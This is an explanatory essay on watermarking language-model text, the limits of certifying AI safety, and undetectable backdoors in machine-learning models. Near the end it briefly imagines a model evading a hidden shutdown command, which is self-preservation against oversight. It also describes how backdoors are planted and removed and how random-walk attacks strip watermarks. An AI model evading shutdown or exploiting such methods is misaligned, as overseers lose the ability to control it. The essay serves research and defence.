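"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that some limits on watermarking are unavoidable. If a scheme has almost no false alarms and marks answers with only t bits of empirical entropy, a tester can expose it with a number of queries exponential in t, by estimating how often each of those answers appears. A tester with unlimited computing time can always detect a watermark by trying every possible key, so undetectability has to rest on a cryptographic assumption. The paper assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography already needs this assumption.

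### Codes that tolerate edits

The undetectable scheme is as fragile to editing as the Gumbel scheme, because both need stretches of text to survive unchanged. Engineers who send data over noisy lines solve a similar problem with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000, and the receiver takes a majority vote in each group. But if a model took its randomness from a code like this, anyone could spot the pattern.

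Christ and Gunn therefore invented pseudorandom codes, which produce strings that look like random bits to anyone without the key. A detector that has the key can recognise these strings even after many errors.

The key is a list of secret parity checks. Each check covers a few positions in the string, and the code is built so that the number of 1s in those positions is even before a little deliberate noise is added. Suppose each check covers three positions, and noise and edits together have flipped 10% of the bits. A check still passes if zero or two of its three bits have flipped, which happens 75.6% of the time. A marked string therefore passes about 756 of 1,000 checks, while a random string passes about half of them, or 500, with a standard deviation of about 16.

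Three positions would be too few in practice. A string of 1,000 bits has about 166 million sets of three positions, and a computer could test them all to find the secret ones. Checks with more positions are harder to find but more likely to contain an error. With 10% of bits flipped, each extra position shrinks the marked string's advantage over a random one in passing a check by a fifth. Christ and Gunn let the number of positions grow like the logarithm of the string's length, which is just slow enough for the detector to keep working.

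The proof that the strings look random relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret list of bits and reveals, for many random subsets of it, whether the number of 1s is odd or even. School algebra is enough to recover the secret when all the answers are correct, but when a fixed share of them is wrong, nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret or even to tell the answers from coin tosses.

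Christ and Gunn need more than the usual form of this assumption. Either the problem must be hard even for attackers with far more than polynomial time, or a second, less familiar problem must also be hard. Their first version of the second assumption was false, as an anonymous reviewer pointed out, but they were able to choose different parameters without losing any results. More recent work still relies on similar assumptions. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) bases an undetectable scheme on a variant of the same noisy-parity problem, and *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) cites the stronger form of the assumption as the basis for pseudorandom codes.

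Christ and Gunn put the code into a text by treating the text as a string of bits and biasing each bit towards the matching bit of the code. Suppose the model gives a 1 a probability of 90%. The program always writes 1 if the code has a 1 there, and writes 1 with a probability of 80% if the code has a 0. The code's bits look like coin tosses, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 90%. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the program copies the code's bit.

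The text is then a noisy copy of the code, and edits only add more noise. The detector checks the text directly and doesn't need to recompute anything from neighbouring words. Christ and Gunn prove that, in long enough text with enough entropy, the mark survives random substitutions that change any fixed share of the bits, as long as that share is below one half.

Deletions are harder to handle because removing one bit shifts all the later ones. Christ and Gunn represent each bit of the code by a long block of random-looking bits, most of which match it. Random deletions shift the blocks a little, but the majority in each block is still right more often than not, and the parity checks can tolerate the remaining errors. This works for any fixed rate of random deletion below 100%, as long as the text doesn't repeat words too often. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom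 Codes* (2024) gives another way to turn a code that tolerates substitutions into one that tolerates insertions and deletions.

The guarantee for any fixed rate of edits is weaker than it sounds, because a higher rate requires a longer text. Christ and Gunn's watermarking theorems also assume that the edits are random, but someone who wants to remove a mark has no reason to edit randomly.

### Letting anyone check

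If the key is secret, only the company can check a text for the mark. Filan asked Aaronson what would happen if the police wanted to know whether OpenAI's model had written a letter that helped terrorists. The police would have to trust the company's answer.

Christ and colleagues note that the company could publish the key without reducing the quality of the text, except in tasks that involve the key itself. But anyone could then keep changing a marked text until the detector no longer found the mark. A rival could also write something horrible, add the mark and blame the company. Aaronson wanted a scheme with two keys, a private one for adding the mark and a public one for checking it, but in 2023 he didn't know how to build one.

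With a digital signature, an author signs a file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with a public one. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) addressed public verification for AI text. Christ and Gunn then added public attribution to their own watermark, while letting the company keep its secret detector. Anyone can run an algorithm that identifies which part of a text the model wrote, and no efficient forger can make the algorithm attribute to the model a passage it didn't write.

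A mark that survives small edits also makes forgery easier, because someone can change "safe" to "unsafe" and the text will still carry the mark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) addresses this by requiring the designer to define which texts count as close. A text close to something the model wrote should pass, and nobody should be able to produce a passing text that isn't close to anything it wrote. In the public version, this should hold even if the forger has the key for checking marks. This definition makes surviving edits compatible with preventing forgery, but a text can be close in spelling and still differ in meaning, since one added "not" can reverse a sentence. A valid mark is therefore good evidence that a model wrote most of a text, but poor evidence that it made a particular claim.

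A mark that identifies individual texts could expose everyone who uses AI to write a private letter, so some people may not want one. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes signals that are too weak to identify any one text reliably but strong enough to estimate what share of a large collection is marked. Suppose the mark raises a text's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. A single score would then give almost no evidence of who wrote the text, but the average score of a million texts would give the marked share to within about one percentage point.

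## Whether a mark can survive editing, and where marks are in use

Christ and Gunn's guarantee covers only random edits. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman, Barak and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, no mark can survive someone who is trying to remove it.

### What the theorem rules out

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. The definition needs the condition about quality because anyone can remove a watermark by replacing the text with gibberish. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified kind of change, such as edits to a limited share of the words.

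They measure quality with a function that grades each answer to a prompt between 0 and 1. The attacker wins by producing an unmarked answer with a grade at least as high as the original's. The new answer doesn't have to mean the same thing, because a student who asked for an essay on the causes of the First World War would be just as happy with a different essay that got the same grade.

One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a changed answer is still as good. The other is that the attacker can make random changes to an answer that often enough preserve its quality, and that a long series of these changes can lead from one good answer to any other. The changes must also "mix", meaning that after a reasonable number of them the result no longer depends on the starting point, as with a pack of cards after enough shuffles.

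In the proof, the attacker repeatedly changes the answer and rejects any change that lowers its grade. After enough steps, the result is a random good answer that is almost unrelated to the original, and so to the secret key. A useful detector rarely flags text unrelated to the key, since that would be a false alarm. If its false alarm rate is one in a thousand, the attacker escapes about 99.9% of the time. The company could set the detector to flag text on weaker evidence, but it would then accuse more people who wrote their own work.

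The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which scheme the company uses. The attacker can make the changes with the help of a much weaker model than the one that wrote the text.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on text from a small version of Meta's Llama 2, marked with three published schemes, including the "green" word method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and a close relative of Aaronson's. For the three schemes, the marked texts scored on average 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above unmarked text before the attack, and 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7 after it. A detection threshold of about 1.6 wrongly flags one unmarked text in twenty, and a threshold of about 3.1 wrongly flags one in a thousand. When GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack, it favoured the originals only slightly, by an average of less than 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, though this average covers only the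 texts on which the attack worked.

### Where the assumptions could fail

Recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing one, so the watermarked model could do the grading itself. Zhang and colleagues expect grading to get easier as models improve. The assumption is weakest for work whose flaws are hard to see. For example, a long computer program might pass the grader after every change and still pick up a bug.

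The assumption about varying the text clearly fails if a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, but the company can't mark that answer either. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking always needs a large supply of good answers, from which the key selects a small part, so an attacker should be able to vary the text wherever a mark is possible.

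This is a strong argument, but it doesn't quite prove the assumption. There may be many good answers but no way to get from one to another through small changes that keep the answer good. Suppose the mark were in an essay's choice and order of arguments instead of its wording. Changing a few words at a time would rarely turn one argument into another without producing nonsense along the way, which the attacker would reject.

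Aaronson considers marks at the level of meaning the interesting research question, because a student can easily remove a mark in the choice of words by asking for the essay in French and putting it through Google Translate. But he doesn't know whether a mark in the ideas is possible, or how to define one. Such a mark would also have fewer choices to use. If an essay offers ten free choices between two equally good arguments, about one in 1,024 unmarked essays will match the key's pattern in all ten by chance, which is too many for a university that checks thousands of essays. An attacker whose own model can suggest different arguments would also still satisfy the theorem's assumption, so the theorem would apply to these marks too.

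Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to help the attacker in another way. They imagine a user who adds arbitrary conditions to a prompt until only one good answer satisfies them all, which leaves no room for a mark. They offer this only as a thought experiment, and models in 2023 couldn't follow such conditions.

The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, such as Christ and Gunn's codes. Weak watermarks are still useful when nobody is trying hard to remove them. For instance, a company that wants to keep AI-written text out of its training data mostly has to recognise text that people copied without thinking about the mark. Weak marks can also make it harder to cheat or mass-produce misinformation.

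### Marking a model instead of a text

A company may also want to prove that someone has stolen its model. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies this for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. The owner, Alice, trains a classifier along with a secret set of trick questions that look like ordinary inputs. Anyone who relies on her classifier gets too many of them wrong, while someone who trained a classifier independently gets nearly all of them right. If Bob, whom Alice suspects of theft, fails the trick questions, he is probably using her classifier.

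The same questions would be an attack if Alice wanted Bob's system to fail. An adversarial defence is a way for Bob to train a classifier that either answers such questions well or flags them as suspicious, without flagging ordinary inputs. Removing Alice's watermark and defending against her attack are therefore nearly the same problem.

Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. In a transferable attack, an attacker produces inputs that look ordinary but fool everyone with comparable computing power, including people who have never seen the attacker's classifier.

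The proof uses a game in which Alice plants a mark and Bob tries to remove it. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so by John von Neumann's 1928 theorem, the game has a definite value when both play as well as possible. If that value favours Bob, his strategy can serve as a defence. If it favours Alice, her questions defeat him. Those questions are a watermark if someone who starts from scratch can still answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody can.

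Głuch and colleagues construct an example of questions that could fool everyone and still look ordinary. A secret line divides a circle into two halves, and the classifier has to say which half each point on the circle is in. Half the points arrive in an encrypted form that still allows computation on them. Alice learns roughly where the line is, picks a point very close to it and sends the point encrypted. Bob is most likely to be wrong about points near the line, but he can't tell that this one is near it. In their proof sketch, a Bob who is wrong about 0.1% of ordinary points could be wrong about roughly 5% of Alice's.

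The theorem also implies, as a rule of thumb, that a defender using about T² steps of computation can build a defence, wherever one exists, against an attacker limited to T steps. If the attacker is limited to a million steps, the defender would use about a trillion. In the talk *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, Gluch suggested that the result helps explain why inputs that fool one language model often fool others. But the theorem is about questions with right answers, so it doesn't settle whether a mark in an essay can last. Bob has to get the answers right, while someone removing a mark from an essay only needs to produce another good essay.

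### Why OpenAI kept its watermark on the shelf

OpenAI had a working text watermark for years before it used one. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had debated the project for about two years and that the watermark had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces the passage.

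In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Willison (2024). But TechSpot reported that about 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use the chatbot less if it marked their text. Aaronson recalls that OpenAI worried about customers leaving for a competitor. Customers would have less reason to leave if every major chatbot marked its text.

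OpenAI gave different reasons in public. It said that its mark held up well against small changes such as paraphrasing but not against translation or rewriting by another model, which made it "trivial" to get around, according to The Decoder (2024). It also worried about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. The technical objection is correct and consistent with the theorem. But OpenAI had known from the start that a determined user could remove the mark, so this objection explains the delay less well than the survey does.

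### Google's tournament

Google DeepMind built a text watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbot in 2024. Aaronson calls it extremely similar to his own proposal, although SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament.

In the simplest version, the program draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. A keyed function of the recent text and the candidate gives each one a score of 0 or 1. The program keeps the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie. To anyone who doesn't know the key, both draws are equally likely to win, so the winner has the same probabilities as a single ordinary draw. With more rounds, the program starts from more candidates (eight for three rounds) and uses new scores in each round.

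The detector recomputes the scores and checks whether the text has too many 1s. In unmarked text, half the scores are 1 on average. In a one-round tournament between two equally likely tokens, the two draws differ half the time. The winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time when the draws differ and half the time when they match, so 62.5% of scores are 1 overall. After 400 such choices, marked text has about 250 ones and unmarked text about 200, a gap of five standard deviations. Aaronson's scheme needs only 100 choices for the same gap, which is why a practical tournament has many rounds. The tournament's advantage is that it keeps some real randomness, so the same key and recent text can still lead to different tokens.

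Google compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no significant difference, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). This is good evidence that the mark didn't make ordinary conversations worse, although average ratings could hide a problem in rare kinds of task. Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author of the study, told Axios that even a very sophisticated method would be useless if it couldn't run at the scale at which people use AI.

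Google also released the code, so other developers can add SynthID-Text to their own models. Checking a text for the mark is harder. In late 2025, people had to apply to Google to use the detector, and Aaronson complained that Google was "stingy" with access. His faculty colleagues had been begging him for a way to tell whether students were cheating with AI, and the mark was little help to them if they couldn't check for it. Google's public checking tools have since accepted images, video and audio, but not text.

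### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of generative AI to make its output identifiable by machine, which has changed providers' commercial incentives to mark it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

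The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it have a simpler way to show that they comply with the law. By 18 November 2026, it had 266 signatories, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Under the code, marking should be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". That qualification matters because a law requiring text marks to survive every attempt at removal would probably be impossible to comply with.

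Companies usually have to mark content in at least two ways, for example with a watermark and signed metadata. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, doesn't need a watermark.

Even a 200-token text is short for reliable detection. Suppose half the tokens are choices between two equally likely candidates and the rest are predictable. With Aaronson's scheme, marked text would score about 250 on average and unmarked text about 200. A detector with a threshold of 250 would wrongly flag about one unmarked text in 2,000 but miss about half of the marked ones.

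Anthropic responded to the law by marking text from new Claude models worldwide, and said that existing models would follow during the transition period, according to Keverenge (2026), *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. In October 2026 it announced a watermark called textGrain (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI applies it to text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex only in the EU, but businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere.

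Californian law wouldn't change that. The state's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but it covers only images, video and audio, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the system, its version and the date. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free public detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for the hidden data and show users what they find, and from 2028 makers of cameras and recorders must offer similar disclosures.

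### What a detector can tell its user

The European code requires companies to offer detection, in principle free of charge. But it restricts the less reliable kinds to specialists, and the law firm PLMJ gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example. Freshfields lists regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers among those who must get free access without limits on volume. Schools are not on its list. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that it is giving researchers access first. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools as of August. Companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that someone with a suspicious text doesn't have to try each one.

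Wider access calls for caution because of false alarms. If a university checks 10,000 honest essays with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, it will accuse about ten innocent students. At one in twenty, a common threshold in research, it would accuse about 500. A stricter threshold accuses fewer innocent students but misses more short or lightly edited AI text.

A correct positive result can also mislead. Southern reported that Claude's mark can appear on a person's own writing if Claude edited it. The detector could then give the same result for a student who wrote an essay and asked for help with the grammar as for one who wrote nothing. This makes OpenAI's worry about non-native speakers more serious, because the problem can arise even when the detector makes no mistake.

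How well a mark survives depends mostly on what people do to the text. Zhang and colleagues reviewed several earlier studies in which paraphrasing had mixed success against marks designed to tolerate edits, because it often left stretches of the original intact or made the text worse. This fits OpenAI's 2024 account, in which paraphrasing did little damage and translation did a lot. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests of its new system again showed that editing can weaken the mark. Anthropic says its mark survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*. Factual passages, like a list of prime numbers, are a problem because the model has little choice of wording in which to place a mark.

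The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence of a text's origin, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer controls how it draws each token and can leave the watermark out from the start.

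## Whether a model can be certified safe by inspecting it

A watermark can show which model wrote a text, but not whether that model is safe to use. Someone who has the model's weights and code seems better placed to find out, because these determine everything the model will do, apart from any random draws. But it is hard to work out from them what the model will do. Theorists have found limits on what an inspector can do, some for programs in general and others for models whose makers may be hiding something.

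### Why no checker works for every program

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has a property such as "never deletes a file". His theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does, provided some programs have the property and others don't. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines", which anyone can check by counting.

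Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI and must stop any that would open a safe. One program checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that no such number exists. Certifying that this program will never open the safe would therefore prove the conjecture.

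The same trick works with any program Q in place of the search. "Run Q, then open the safe" is safe exactly when Q never stops, so we could use a perfect gatekeeper to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, stops if the algorithm predicts that it will run forever, and otherwise runs forever, so the prediction would be wrong.

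If a program must never open a safe, seeing it do so once proves it is unsafe, but a thousand steps without a violation don't prove that it won't open the safe on the next one. A rule that every customer must eventually get an answer is even harder to check, because no finite record can prove in general that a program obeys or breaks the rule.

A time limit makes the problem solvable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs, so on those it is barely faster than running them.

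A practical gatekeeper could accept only programs that contain no command for opening the safe, without determining whether each program it rejects is dangerous. This rule would reject the Goldbach program, which is probably harmless, but would never accept a dangerous one.

Any such rulebook must reject some safe programs. One example is a program that contains a copy of the rulebook, searches for grounds on which the rulebook would approve the program, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't approve this program, because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore never opens the safe and is harmless. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook. Programs like this are contrived, and Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs showed that typical programs rarely cause the problem.

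### Searching for one bad input

A single pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always stops. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out checking one pass, and in principle an inspector could try every input. In practice there are too many inputs to try, since a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts.

A cleverer search may not help either. Aaronson notes that deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for this would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A small network of ReLU neurons shows why. A ReLU neuron, a common type, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

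Suppose the inputs x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and we want to know whether "x is 1, or y is 1, or z is 0". A neuron that computes z − x − y outputs 1 if this condition fails, which happens only when x and y are 0 and z is 1. In the other seven cases it outputs 0. To check a long list of such conditions, we can give each one its own neuron and have a final neuron subtract all their outputs from 1. The final neuron outputs 1 only if every condition holds.

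Finding an input that makes this network output 1 therefore means satisfying the whole list. This is the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest in NP. With 100 inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and no known method is fast for every list.

If an output of 1 counts as misbehaviour, a single bad input is a short proof that the network is unsafe, but there is no known short proof, in general, that a network has none. The worst case may also be misleading, since nobody designs ordinary networks to encode hard puzzles. Aaronson therefore prefers questions like Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns random networks.

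### What the impossibility papers prove

Several recent papers use these theorems to argue that nobody can solve alignment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values conflict and change, and that even with a fixed target, no general method can certify that a system will meet it in open-ended use. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind language models, can require an exponential amount of memory.

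Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and don't show that every system or property is hard to check. They count against any claim to have a universal test for alignment. But a developer has to certify only one system, and can choose one that is easier to check.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) goes further and concludes that a truly general AI can't be verifiably safe over time. The paper assumes that such an AI can run any program and rewrite itself without limit. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide in every case whether the AI is safe, or whether a safe AI will still be safe after its next change. The paper also argues that having a second AI supervise the first wouldn't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and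 need its own supervisor.

Melo and colleagues had proposed restricting AI to finite designs that always halt, so that someone could check them. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every safety claim that holds across all finite systems. But Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an inspector can check a single finite system, though this could take impractically long.

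The paper understates the importance of this concession. Developers could refuse any change to an AI unless it comes with a proof that the AI will stay safe. They would lose some harmless improvements, just as the gatekeeper loses the Goldbach program, but Rice's theorem doesn't establish how large that loss would be. The supervisor also doesn't have to be a general AI, because although finding a proof may take great intelligence, a program that checks each step can be small enough for people to inspect.

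So the general barriers don't rule out certifying systems that are built to be checkable. Today's language models aren't built that way. Developers train them on examples instead of deriving them from a specification, and nobody has formally stated what a proof of safety would have to show.

### The cost of agreeing on many goals

Before anyone can certify that an AI serves a person's goals, the AI and the person have to agree on how well an outcome meets those goals. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this agreement takes. Alice, a person, and Rob, a robot, each estimate the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. They start with different beliefs about the situation and exchange messages, revising their estimates after each one. They agree once their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ.

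Aaronson had already proved that Alice and Rob would need only about 1/(δε²) messages if they started with the same beliefs. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, however complicated the situation. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared beliefs, since people and AIs can't count on having them. The guarantee then becomes about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible situations. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the situation, D is about 10³⁰.

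For M tasks and N agents, the guarantee is on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. These formulas are upper bounds, so a particular pair might agree much sooner. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that no protocol can avoid the cost of agreeing when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. If the agents have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, the guarantees get exponentially worse.

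Rational agents do eventually agree, and these results concern the resources they need to get there. The results suggest keeping the list of goals short and the range of situations narrow, instead of trying to align an AI with every human value at once. Agreement also doesn't guarantee safety, because Alice and Rob could agree on a wrong estimate.

### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

An inspector may also face a trainer who is trying to deceive them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on applications that Snoogle hasn't seen and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the program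 approves it. Snoogle can then charge applicants to alter their applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues define such a backdoor by comparing two training methods. The first is the honest method that the client asked for. The second produces a model together with a key, and anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at telling which method produced a given model. The definition has a black-box version, in which the algorithm can only query the model, and a much stronger white-box version, in which it can also read the weights.

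The black-box theorem applies to every classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help a rival alter a new one. The backdoor can also survive if the bank trains the model a little further. But someone who reads the weights could find the backdoor, as Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan.

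The white-box theorems are more alarming but cover far fewer models. One covers random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a network is random and training sets only the later weights. It assumes that continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard. CLWE belongs to a family of problems that involve detecting or recovering a secret from many slightly inaccurate equations. The other theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, is hard. In both cases Snoogle can follow the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheat only in choosing the "random" numbers, and the cheating stays hidden even if the bank sees those numbers.

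This also limits what anyone can certify about honest models. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that were never fooled by small changes to an input. If that method had an undetectable backdoor, some models that seemed to come from it could be fooled on every input. No efficient test could distinguish them from the robust models, so no such test could certify that the robust models were robust.

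Neither white-box theorem covers language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. In 2024, other researchers extended the idea to some language models, using a very powerful way of scrambling programs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) say in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this method is far from practical and that even the honest models would have to contain scrambled circuits.

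### Doubts about the proofs

The backdoor based on CLWE is less useful to Snoogle than it seemed. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Christ and Gunn with noticing that someone without the key can efficiently fool the model, even more effectively than the key's owner can. The 2022 paper had not analysed what outsiders could do. Its proof that nobody can detect the tampering still stands, but the key gives its owner no advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov and colleagues have since constructed backdoors that do give the key's owner a provable advantage in some many-layered networks of a restricted design.

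*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out a different weakness in the theorem about ReLU networks. The theorem guarantees only that an inspector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the networks grow, whereas cryptographers normally require it to shrink faster than one divided by any fixed power of the size. If it shrinks more slowly, an inspector who examines many models from the same trainer might eventually notice the tampering.

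In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that attacks some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. CLWE doesn't depend on that extra structure. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) proved in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* that anyone who could solve CLWE efficiently could also solve the ordinary learning-with-errors problem, whose hardness rests on problems about lattices in general. The attack therefore doesn't seem to affect the 2022 theorem.

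That could change. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, written by a panel of cryptographers, predicts that the attack will improve. The ReLU theorem doesn't rely on lattices, and the black-box theorem can use any secure signature scheme. Breaking learning with errors would harm encryption but could help inspectors, because the proof that they must fail would no longer apply.

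### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor could also be a safety measure. Aaronson imagines developers hiding a shutdown command, ROSEBUD456, so well that even the model couldn't find it in its own weights. But the model could evade the command without finding it, either by running inside a program that replaces any output that looks like a response to a shutdown command, or by training a second AI that lacks the backdoor. Aaronson considers even defining an unremovable backdoor an open problem.

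Methods that could remove a hidden shutdown command could also remove a backdoor from the bank's model. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

The method builds on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 48 reliably, we pick a random number, say 60. We use the program to compute 37 + 60, which is 97, and 48 − 60, which is 88 modulo 100. We then use it to add 97 and 88, which gives 85, the right answer. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. If we repeat this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result is right at least 99% of the time.

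We ran the program only on randomly chosen inputs, where it is usually right, and never learned which inputs it gets wrong. An attacker might have made it fail on 37 + 48, but we never ran it on that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar for models that predict a number. Suppose the true answer is a nearly linear function of n input features. To check a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the correct answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. This requires no training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. Training a new linear model would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

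The method loses accuracy because extending a line magnifies small errors. For a final error of at most δ, the basic version needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the model's error must be 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the defender's answer. A second version magnifies errors somewhat less, if the noise in the true answers is harmless.

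Another of their methods cleans a whole model at once. It works when a limited number of strong patterns determine the right answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures the strength of each with trusted data. Any accurate model would lead the defender to the same patterns, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result.

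These guarantees hold however the attacker built the model, and the defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few examples. They do assume that the true answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. That may be reasonable for some predictions about loans or taxes, but nobody has shown that it is true of good answers to a chatbot's users. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

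Clients could also check the training instead of the finished model, as the 2022 paper suggested. Snoogle would have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers that the bank supplied. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This check also helps only if the bank already knows which algorithm it wants, and many clients hire a company because they don't know which one to use.

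A backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker can't control the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only plant a backdoor through the labels of poisoned training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the secret trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

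Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and neither did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn. The defender needs a representative set of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to Snoogle, which controls the random numbers as well as the data.

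### When a defender can win

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and two colleagues at ARC asked which kinds of model can be defended against backdoors. The 2022 paper had shown that inspecting a model in advance may be hopeless, so they let the defender wait until a particular input arrives and then decide whether it is the trigger.

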